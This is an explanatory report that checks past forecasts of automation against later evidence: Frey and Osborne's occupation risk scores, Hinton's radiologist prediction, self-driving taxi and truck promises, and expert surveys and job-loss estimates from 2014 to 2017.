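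Average wages rose by 26 percent in the high-risk group, 21 percent in the moderate group and 22 percent in the low-risk group. Consumer prices rose by about 23 percent, so most workers gained little or nothing in real terms. The high-risk occupations did not fall behind the others, although their average was pulled up by people working as models, whose pay more than doubled.

The newer measure of exposure did not predict job losses either. Employment in the occupations where Copilot was most useful grew by 4 percent between 2019 and 2024, while employment in those where it was least useful fell by about 1 percent. Employers made little use of chatbots for most of this period, so the comparison is weak evidence about their later effects.

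### Which bottlenecks gave way

In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected all three bottlenecks to last for at least a decade or two. They thought robots would gradually improve at manual work first, and that creative and social work would be automated last, but so far the order has been almost the reverse.

Creative work changed most. In 2013 Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 0.04 for writers and authors and 0.06 for editors. They explained that a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's to make a subtle joke. According to Broady and colleagues, Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz had reported by 2024 that people found jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 at least as funny as jokes written by people. Chatbots also write stories and reports, and other programs compose songs from a written description.

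Frey and Osborne contradicted their own scores on software. They wrote that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", since programs could learn from large databases of code. But their classifier gave developers of software applications a score of only 0.04, presumably because their work requires originality. The written prediction was the better forecast. In February 2026 Spotify reported that its best developers no longer wrote code themselves, and the AI company Anthropic has estimated that AI could do nearly 75 percent of programmers' tasks.

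Social intelligence has become a weaker barrier to automation. Frey and Osborne pointed out in 2013 that no program had managed to convince the judges of an annual contest that it was human. Chatbots can now hold long conversations on almost any subject. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues at the University of Geneva gave several chatbots standard tests of emotional intelligence. The chatbots got 82 percent of the answers right, compared with 56 percent for people. But choosing the best answer on a test is much easier than calming a frightened patient, and Broady and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT's answers to medical questions offered less hope and comfort than people's.

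Frey and Osborne reconsidered their forecast in a 2023 essay, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They accepted that chatbots had made it possible to automate many on-screen social exchanges, and largely stopped treating social interaction as a bottleneck to automating work done by text. They kept the bottleneck for care workers and negotiators who deal with people face to face, arguing that meeting someone in person was still hard to replace. They also expected the new tools to help less skilled people do work such as writing, which would bring more competition and lower pay before it brought mass job losses.

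Physical skill has proved the most durable bottleneck. Robots have improved a great deal, but people still do nearly all the roofing, cleaning and dishwashing. In demonstrations, a Boston Dynamics robot can walk, grasp things and recover when it drops an object, all with a single AI model, and a four-legged robot has learned to play badminton. Frey and Osborne were right to doubt that engineers would fully solve perception and manipulation within a decade or two, but their classifier still gave high scores to many jobs that are hard to automate for this reason.

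Copilot, one of the first AI systems to enter millions of workplaces, was suited to different jobs from those that Frey and Osborne scored as high risk in 2013. They had put 21 of the 34 occupations in which Copilot was least useful at high risk, including roofers, cement masons and dishwashers. Of the 36 in which it was most useful, they had put only 15 at high risk. They had put another 12 at low risk, including mathematicians, economics teachers and public relations specialists. The comparison covers only a chatbot, so it leaves out what robots may do in future.

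Frey and Osborne also expected that in the near future computers would mainly replace low-paid workers with little education, and advised them to "acquire creative and social skills". Writing is a creative occupation, and it has turned out to be one of those where Copilot is most useful, although the number of writers and authors still grew by 4 percent between 2019 and 2024.

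## Forecasts for radiologists and drivers

Some experts predicted when machines would take over the jobs of radiologists and drivers. Frey and Osborne did not give dates for any particular job. In 2013 they scored physicians, a group that includes radiologists, at 0.004 and drivers of heavy trucks at 0.79. Employment has since grown in both groups.

### Hinton's forecast for radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He was speaking at a conference that the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. *Is the Singularity Near?*, an essay on a medical imaging website, quotes him as then saying, "People should stop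 training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would "do better than radiologists", because it would get much more experience. Then he hedged: "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

Hinton's statement combines a forecast of what AI would be able to do by 2021, or 2026 at the latest, with advice that makes sense only if hospitals were about to need fewer radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, also distinguishes the forecast from the advice, and recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. Hinton repeated the forecast to a journalist soon afterwards. When readers of the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2017) discussed it that March, one suggested checking back in five years.

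Hospitals kept training radiologists. A Learning Day's *AI isn’t replacing radiologists* (2025) cites a record 1,208 training posts in the United States in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before, and the highest vacancy rates ever. Christoph Herpfer, a health economist, told Fortune that the number of active radiologists grew by about 10 percent in ten years. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota expanded its radiology staff by 55 percent between 2016 and 2025, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

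Radiologists' average pay reached $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent over those years, so the real increase was about 9 percent. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a higher average for 2025, $571,000.

In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him. In a conversation that Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises, he said he was off by about a factor of three, which would move his predicted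 date from 2021 to about 2031.

The narrower reading makes part of the capability forecast defensible, but not the advice to stop training radiologists. The American College of Radiology's research institute counted about 37,500 radiologists in 2023, so each year without new trainees would eventually have reduced the country's supply by about 3 percent, at a time of shortage.

### Why accurate software did not remove the job

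Hinton was right almost immediately in one narrow sense. CheXNet, a 2017 program trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists and could run on an ordinary computer. Yet demand for radiologists reached a record, as Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Part of the reason is that a radiologist must notice anything wrong on a chest X-ray, while a program like CheXNet checks for a short list of diseases.

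Programs also do worse on data their makers didn't test them on. They can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at a different hospital, according to the summary of Mousa's article in Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*. John Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 how this can happen. Their network could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was far more common in one system's images than in the others'. The network could therefore score well partly by identifying the hospital system, which didn't help with patients elsewhere.

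A hospital with a reliable program still needs permission to use it without a doctor. American regulators have cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but mostly as aids, and federal rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that they could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. The AuntMinnie opinion article *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* responds that the technology is not ready and that patients would bear the risk. Katz's remark suggests that rules explain some of the delay in replacing radiologists, but nobody has tested this by removing the rules.

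Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep a doctor involved. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. About 56 percent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and about 73 percent did when an AI had spotted the bleeding. Radiologists who fear such a verdict may also work more slowly, because they will take time over every AI warning, including the false ones.

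Even software that interpreted images perfectly would leave most of a radiologist's job. Radiologists spend only 36 percent of their time interpreting images, according to Slashdot's summary, and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients, teaching and administration. If software took over all the interpreting, the remaining work would fill 64 percent of the old hours. Hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once the number of patients grew by 56 percent, assuming the other tasks grew at the same rate.

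Demand has been growing quickly. Americans had about 74 million CT scans (three-dimensional X-rays) in 2016, according to the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, and about 93 million in 2023, according to Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues. The number of scans rose by about a quarter in those seven years, faster than the number of radiologists. Fortune attributes the wider growth in demand for health care to an ageing population and the spread of insurance. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the workforce could no longer keep up with the scans doctors ordered.

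Some of these reasons are likely to last longer than others. Better training data can fix poor performance at new hospitals, and governments can change rules, but patients will probably still want someone to explain a diagnosis. Employment has held up, but hardly anyone has yet tried to do without radiologists. Only 48 percent of American radiologists used AI at all in 2025, for tasks such as deciding which scans to read first and summarising reports. It is therefore risky to treat radiology as proof that AI does not replace workers, as the headline of CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* does.

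### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence of what AI can now do in radiology comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, half had this double reading. For the other half, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest score.

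Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual method, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. In earlier results from the trial, AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

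This is a large gain in accuracy and a large saving in labour, but a doctor looked at every image, so the trial did not test software alone. Much of the saving came from dropping the second reading, but most mammograms in the United States already get only one. Even if AI cut reading time by 44 percent for every kind of scan, radiologists' total working time would fall by only 16 percent, because reading takes up about a third of it. A 19 percent rise in the number of scans would use up the time saved.

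### Levy and Murnane on driving

An interviewee in Issue Number One compared AI in medicine with early self-driving cars, which "needed twice as many people as a normal car to drive". But the first well-known error about driving was to underestimate machines. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers do well at tasks people can reduce to rules. They wrote that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic takes in so much at once that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the driver's behavior.

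Evidence from 2004 supported the forecast that driving would be hard to automate. In March of that year, the US defence research agency DARPA held a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles in the desert, and the best one travelled less than eight miles. But five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and in October 2010 Google announced that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles, with a person ready to take over. Frey and Osborne cited this reversal in 2013.

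Levy and Murnane gave no date, so their claim cannot be scored strictly. They were right that nobody could write down all the rules, but they did not foresee that engineers could train programs on examples of traffic instead. Their view held up much better as practical advice than it seemed to in 2013. No company offered driverless taxi rides to the general public until 2020, so someone who became a taxi driver in 2004 had at least sixteen years before such competition appeared.

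### The promises of 2013 to 2017

Google's progress convinced car makers and technology firms that the remaining problems were small. Many of them announced dates.

| Company and year | Promise | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 | Its cars still needed a driver to supervise | Too high |
| Volvo, 2013 | 100 self-driving cars on ordinary roads around Gothenburg by 2017 | Families tried cars that they had to supervise | Too high |
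| BMW, 2016 | A fully self-driving car in production by 2021 | The 2021 model offered driver assistance | Too high |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of taxis without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 | Too high |
| Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most of its rides by 2021 | People drove almost all of them | Too high |
| Tesla, 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | An owner reported a coast-to-coast trip without intervening at the end of 2025 | Right but late |
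| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxi services on a large scale in 2019 | A small paid service ran in San Francisco from 2022; the company gave up in 2024 | Too high |

None of the seven forecasts came true on time. They are not a random sample, and the companies had reason to sound optimistic to investors and to engineers they wanted to hire. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious, and their median forecast for when machines could drive trucks was 2027.

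A more modest forecast would have been correct. Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. The companies in the table were wrong mainly because they assumed that a car that could drive on some roads would soon be able to drive on nearly all of them, at a price customers would pay.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

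Waymo now operates in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*) and gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). FutureSearch (2026) uses recall filings from November to put the fleet at 4,488 cars. Roughly 70 percent of the fleet was in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in September, based on Bloomberg estimates reproduced in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Other firms also run driverless taxis, including the Chinese company Baidu, which reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

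Waymo's cars drive well on city streets. The company calculates that over 270 million miles they were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher interviewed by Sataua, cautions that the software keeps changing, so results from earlier miles may not apply to today's cars. The cars have had more trouble on freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three drove into a closed construction zone, and that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every city.

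The service also still needs people. Remote staff helped Waymo's California cars 161,824 times between July and September, or about four times per hundred rides, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of regulators' data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars had no passenger aboard for almost 48 percent of their miles. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other ventures lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter on revenue of $372 million.

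Half a million rides a week is a substantial business but a small share of the market. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, Waymo's cars do the work of a little over 6,000 drivers. Uber's customers took about 270 million trips a week worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, counting deliveries, which is more than 500 times Waymo's total. Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The 2026 target looks too high, because Waymo would have to add about 3,500 cars within weeks of the November filings.

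### Trucks and truck drivers

Many people wrongly expected self-driving trucks to arrive before self-driving taxis, because a truck spends most of its time on a known highway route. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, explains that highways are easy for people because little happens on them, but an automated system must also handle rare emergencies, and a heavy truck at speed takes a long way to stop. A broken-down truck can block several lanes, and the law requires someone to put out warning flares or triangles, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. Starsky Robotics and Locomation shut down, and Waymo and Uber abandoned their truck projects.

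The American leader in self-driving trucks is Aurora, whose chief executive, Chris Urmson, used to run Google's self-driving project. In its third-quarter results, Aurora (2022) planned to launch its trucking service by the end of 2024. The service launched between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, about four months late, though Aurora soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. The forecast covered a much shorter period than most of those in the table, and the trucks had to manage only one route for it to come true.

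Aurora set bolder growth targets. It had five driverless trucks in October 2025 and aimed for ten by the end of that year and hundreds by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). In July 2026 the company still expected to put hundreds on the road that year (Aurora, 2026). By June its trucks had driven 440,000 miles, about as far as all American tractor-trailers together drive in a minute or two. Paxton counts ten driverless routes across the southern states.

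A rival, Kodiak, has about 35 trucks and mostly hauls sand for oil and gas drilling, away from public highways. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that California issued its first permits to test driverless trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak, only in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules that allowed them.

Forecasters expected truckers to be losing jobs by now or soon. In December 2016 the White House estimated that automated vehicles might threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million American driving jobs, including at least 80 percent of those in heavy trucks. It gave no date, so the estimate cannot be scored. In 2017 Goldman Sachs forecast losses of up to 300,000 driving jobs a year at the peak of the shift to automated vehicles. That same year the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body,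 calculated that driverless trucks could reduce the demand for drivers in America and Europe by 50 to 70 percent by 2030, making up to 4.4 million of them redundant.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.70 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2016 and 2.07 million in 2024, a rise of more than a fifth. This fits Handel's wider study, in which occupations that writers had called vulnerable grew about as fast as others. The rise is weak evidence of how driverless trucks affect employment, because they were only being tested on American highways in those years.

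The 2030 forecast is not yet due, but the United States is already very unlikely to reach its lower figure, a halving of the number of drivers. A driver can legally drive for at most eleven hours before a ten-hour rest, so a driverless truck might do the work of two people. The halving would therefore take about 500,000 driverless trucks. Aurora's manufacturing partner is due to build up to 1,000 in 2027, enough to replace about 2,000 drivers, or one in a thousand.

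### From first demonstration to wide use

The table separates three stages for each task.

| Task | First demonstration | First approval or service without a person | Use in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading chest X-rays | 2017: CheXNet detects pneumonia | 2022: a European approval, for reporting normal X-rays only | About half of American radiologists use some form of AI |
| Driving a taxi | 2015: a blind man rides alone through Austin in a Google car | 2020: Phoenix | Over 500,000 Waymo rides a week |
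| Driving a truck on a highway | 2016: 120 miles in Colorado with nobody in the driver's seat | 2025: Dallas to Houston | Ten Aurora routes |

The first limited use without a person came five to nine years after a demonstration, and machines working alone still do less than a tenth of the work nationally in all three cases. Hinton and the car makers based their claims about widespread use (the last column) on demonstrations (the first column).

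It is still hard to predict when driverless cars will be widely used, even now that they work, because differences in growth rates compound. Waymo more than tripled its rides in 2025. If its rides tripled every year from now on, they would reach half of Uber's 2025 total in about five years. But its rides in California grew by 50 percent in the year to September 2026, and at that rate it would take about fourteen years.

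## Expert surveys and job-loss estimates, 2014 to 2017

Hinton's and the car makers' views may not have been typical of expert opinion. Between 2014 and 2017, several organisations polled larger groups of experts, and others published estimates of how many jobs automation would eliminate.

### The Pew canvass of 2014

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University asked whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Pew invited more than 12,000 people to take part, and 1,896 people answered between November 2013 and January 2014, according to its report *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014). Some of those invited were widely quoted on technology or had made good predictions in earlier rounds, and others belonged to email lists of internet researchers or to Pew's own mailing list. Pew called this a canvassing,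 not a survey, and warned that the results applied only to those who took part. Only 19 percent described their main interest as research science, and a third chose "other".

The experts split almost evenly on whether automation would destroy more jobs than it created over the next decade, with 48 percent saying yes and 52 percent no. Those who said yes thought automation was spreading from factories to offices and would move faster than earlier changes, leaving people less time to retrain. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, expected self-driving vehicles to mean "the immediate end of taxi drivers and truck drivers". Most who said no argued that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed. Others thought that some work needed human empathy or creativity, that ten years was too short, or that laws and customs would slow automation.

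The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 143.9 million employed Americans in 2013 and about 163 million in 2025. Unemployment fell from 7.4 percent to a little over 4 percent. The population also grew, but the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job rose from about 76 percent to almost 81 percent.

The forecast cannot be scored as Pew worded it, because nobody has counted all the jobs that machines removed and created. These figures do not settle it, since machines could have removed more jobs than they created while hospitals and restaurants hired for other reasons. But many of the 48 percent also expected masses of people to become effectively unemployable, which was an overestimate.

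Some of the majority's reasons proved more accurate than others. David Clark of MIT wrote that devices would not be truly autonomous by 2025, which was roughly right for most machines at work. Pamela Rutledge, a media psychologist, listed creativity and problem-solving among the things machines could not do, but by 2025 chatbots were doing a good deal of both. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, expected the working week to keep shrinking, as Keynes had. The average week in American private companies fell from about 34.5 hours in 2014 to 34.2 in 2025.

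Axios' *How automation could endanger capitalism* reports that in a 2017 follow-up by Pew, 30 percent of more than 1,400 experts expected technology to eliminate more jobs than it created. The follow-up was mainly about whether training programmes could keep up, so this figure does not show that experts had become less worried.

### Economists' panels

In February 2014 the Initiative on Global Markets (2014), a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked a panel of prominent American economists whether they agreed that automation had not historically reduced US employment. The Clark Center's *Robots* page shows that 34 of the 42 who responded agreed and one disagreed. They were more divided about pay. Fifteen agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median wages, and nine disagreed.

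The 2014 question was about the past, so the panel made no forecast. In September 2017 the centre asked whether robots and AI were likely to substantially increase the number of people in rich countries who are out of work for long periods. The Clark Center's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* page lists 16 economists who agreed, 12 who were uncertain and nine who disagreed. The panel had been almost unanimous that machines had not reduced employment in the past, but it was far from sure that this pattern would continue.

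Australian economists were more confident. Borland reports in *Robots, Artificial Intelligence and the 'Future of Work'* that when they answered essentially the same question, 58 percent disagreed and 18 percent agreed. He suggests that the Americans were less confident because they remembered the Great Recession, and because more of them gave weight to the question's awkward condition that job training and labour market institutions stay fixed. A European panel was also divided, according to Chicago Booth Review.

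Long-term unemployment has not risen since. About 1.7 million Americans had been out of work for more than half a year in 2017, and roughly as many in 2025, when the labour force was larger. In the European Union the long-term rate fell from more than 3 percent to about 2 percent. The evidence so far favours the economists who disagreed, but the question had no deadline and was conditional on training and institutions staying fixed, which they did not. Only William Nordhaus of Yale gave a time frame, strongly disagreeing "for at least the next 20 years", so his forecast can be scored in 2037. The American panel has since become less certain. In May 2026 almost two-thirds said they did not know whether AI would substantially raise unemployment within ten years, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

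### Five million jobs by 2020

The World Economic Forum made a much shorter-term forecast in its press release *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), which predicted a net loss of over 5 million jobs in 15 major economies within five years.

For its *Future of Jobs* report, the World Economic Forum asked heads of human resources at large employers how they expected each type of job to change, and applied their answers to the whole workforce. They expected office and administrative jobs to fall by 4.9 percent, which meant a loss of 4.8 million out of about 97 million. The same calculation for the other types of job brought the totals to 7.1 million jobs lost and 2 million gained. The 7.1 million is the sum of net losses in the types of job expected to shrink, so it understates gross losses.

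The loss of 5.1 million jobs was also small, at less than half a percent of the roughly 1.1 billion workers covered by the Forum's job figures. Those figures exclude China, for which the Forum had no comparable data. The employers did not attribute most of the loss to AI. They correctly expected that AI would not have advanced far enough by 2020 to affect employment widely, and they considered political instability a bigger threat to jobs.

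The International Labour Organization estimated that 114 million fewer people worldwide had jobs in 2020 than in 2019, more than twenty times the Forum's figure. The pandemic caused this drop, so judging the forecast against the 2020 total would make it look far too low for reasons unrelated to office software.

A comparison that stops in 2019 is fairer, though it cuts the forecast period short by a year. By then the United States alone had added more than 8 million jobs since 2015, which is consistent with the gain the Forum had expected there. IT-Online lists the United States, Britain, Mexico, Turkey and the countries of South-East Asia as the only five of the 15 economies with a positive outlook. Germany and Japan were among those expected to lose jobs. But between 2015 and 2019 employment grew by more than 2 million in Germany and more than 3 million in Japan, and in both countries it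 was still higher in 2020, despite the pandemic, than in 2015. The forecast of job losses was therefore too high for those two countries on either date. If the Forum was estimating the effect of particular changes and not total employment, no published statistic could test its forecast.

The pandemic matters less for forecasts about 2025, because American unemployment fell from almost 15 percent in April 2020 to below 4 percent by early 2022. Some distortion remains. Governments spent heavily to revive demand, which may have created jobs for people whom machines would otherwise have left unemployed, but a shortage of workers also gave employers more reason to automate.

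### Estimates for the 2020s and 2030s

In November 2015 Andy Haldane, chief economist of the Bank of England, said that up to 15 million British jobs and 80 million American ones could be at risk of automation. In 2017 the accountancy firm PwC put 30 percent of British jobs and 38 percent of American jobs at high risk by the early 2030s. Both estimates started from Frey and Osborne's work and were similarly vague about what "at risk" meant.

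The research firm Forrester made a more definite forecast that automation would remove 17 percent of American jobs by 2027, for a net loss of 7 percent. Nextgov's *Predictions for What Robots Will Do to the U.S. Workforce* (2017) says that Forrester assumed one new job for every 15 lost. That ratio would produce a net loss of about 16 percent, so the 7 percent figure must depend on something this account omits.

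The consultancy McKinsey published the widest range, estimating that machines could displace between almost none and a third of work activities by 2030, according to Job Market Monitor's *The future of work* (2017). McKinsey thought full employment was possible only if most displaced workers found new work within a year. At the top of the range, as many as 800 million people worldwide would be displaced. MIT Technology Review's *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs* (2018) quotes a headline that robots might "steal" that many jobs in 13 years, which presented the highest estimate almost as a prediction.

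| Estimate | Net or gross | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum: 5.1 million fewer jobs | Net | 2020 | Too high in Germany and Japan; the pandemic spoils the overall test |
| Haldane: 15 million British and 80 million American jobs at risk | Gross | No date | Impossible to score |
| Forrester: 17% of US jobs lost, 7% after new jobs | Both | 2027 | Net figure almost certainly too high |
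| McKinsey: up to a third of work activities displaced | Gross | 2030 | Not yet due; almost any outcome fits the range |
| PwC: 38% of US and 30% of British jobs at high risk | Gross | Early 2030s | Impossible to score as worded |

Forrester's net figure implies that about 143 million Americans will be employed in 2027. About 163 million were employed in 2025, so employment would have to fall by 20 million in two years for the forecast to be right. The gross figure is harder to judge because American private employers cut about 7 million jobs in an ordinary quarter and add slightly more, and nobody records which cuts were due to machines.

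### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

Unlike these estimates, those in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) came from the people who were building the technology. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions. Respondents had studied in similar places to non-respondents but were somewhat less senior and less often cited.

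The main question defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents also estimated when machines would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, with each task put to a few dozen of them. All these forecasts were about capability and did not cover how many employers would use the machines.

Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The rest gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The median date is the year when the average curve reaches 50 percent. For machines that could do every task, the median date was 2061, 45 years after the survey.

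Walsh surveyed a broader group the next year and got nearly the same answer, 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. The public's answer was much earlier, 2039, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Walsh's experts were also more cautious than the public about how many occupations machines could take over.

### Tasks whose outcome is known

The table converts the medians for ten tasks into dates. "Too late" means that machines could do the task well before the median date.

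| Task | Median date | What happened | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019: the program Pluribus beat leading professionals | About right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots could fold clothes by 2025, but more slowly | At least 3 years too early |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | By 2023, for most widely spoken languages | About right |
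| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2024 | About 2022 | About right |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021: OpenAI's Codex | 3 years too late |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the instructions | 2024 | Not by 2025 | Too early |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020: DeepMind's Agent57, on the standard set of 57 | 5 years too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023: GPT-4 | 3 years too late |
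| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025: a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a paper where the best student got 90 | 25 years too late |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2026, at least when people pose the problem | More than 30 years too late |

Five of the ten dates were too late and two were too early, but this count is unfair to the researchers. In 2026, a forecast for 2050 can be scored only if machines have already done the task, which makes the forecast too late. The Putnam contest, for example, would not be in the table if machines still could not win it.

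The eight tasks with median forecast dates up to 2026 give a better test. Machines could do six of them by those dates. Perfectly calibrated medians would produce four on average, and six or more about one time in seven by chance, even if the tasks were independent. These results are therefore only weak evidence that the researchers were too cautious.

The forecasting errors in mathematics are too large to excuse this way. Researchers expected the best program to take 34 years to go from far below the level of good students to above the best students, but it took nine. They also expected programs to take six times as long to succeed at the Putnam mathematics contest as at folding laundry, but programs succeeded at the contest first.

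### Later rounds, and tasks against occupations

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019, in which the median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2060. By then, researchers had moved their forecasts for several narrower tasks earlier but had hardly changed the one for human-level intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which widened the survey from two publication venues to six and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent.

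| Round | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen over the next year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider sample does not explain the jump, because researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest. Forecasts for narrower tasks do not explain it either, because their average date moved by only one year. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers brought forward the dates of 21 and pushed back 11.

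In 2023 the researchers still expected machines to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Clay Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The first forecast, for 2045, was still almost 20 years too late.

For the last column of the table, some respondents were instead asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The dates for occupations were later than those for tasks by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. These answers seem inconsistent, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

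Grace and colleagues do not know why answers to the occupation and task questions differed. Before answering the occupation question, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and picturing real jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have predicted when the technology would be adopted, despite instructions not to. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

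Other details of the wording also affected the forecasts. In 2023, the median forecast for machines doing every task was 17 years away among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied. In 2016, those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had taken theirs in North America. The 2061 estimate was therefore imprecise, and a writer could have cited the same survey to support a date in the 2040s or the 2130s.

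AI researchers also expected their own work to be among the last to be automated. In 2016 they expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027 and work in shops by 2031, but thought that AI research would take most of a century or longer. In the 2023 round of the survey, respondents who were asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could do most often named a job in computing or mathematics.

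### Why the errors went in opposite directions

Employers and consultants produced most of the job-loss estimates, and AI researchers produced the capability dates, so each group may have been wrong for its own reasons. But if Pew had told its respondents in 2014 that by 2025 machines would write good essays and working code and beat the best students at mathematics, more of them would presumably have predicted a net loss of jobs, making their employment forecast less accurate.

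The mistake about jobs must therefore come mainly from the later steps, adoption and demand, as it did in radiology. Gross job-loss figures also leave out new jobs.

Machines succeeded mostly at writing, programming and mathematics, rather than at driving, which had worried Boyd, or at the manual jobs that Frey and Osborne had scored as high risk.

Most of those successes were also recent. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, so by 2025 employers had had less than three years to reorganise their work around it. Although employment in 2025 is a good test of forecasts for that year, it is therefore a poor guide to whether the estimates for the 2030s are too high.

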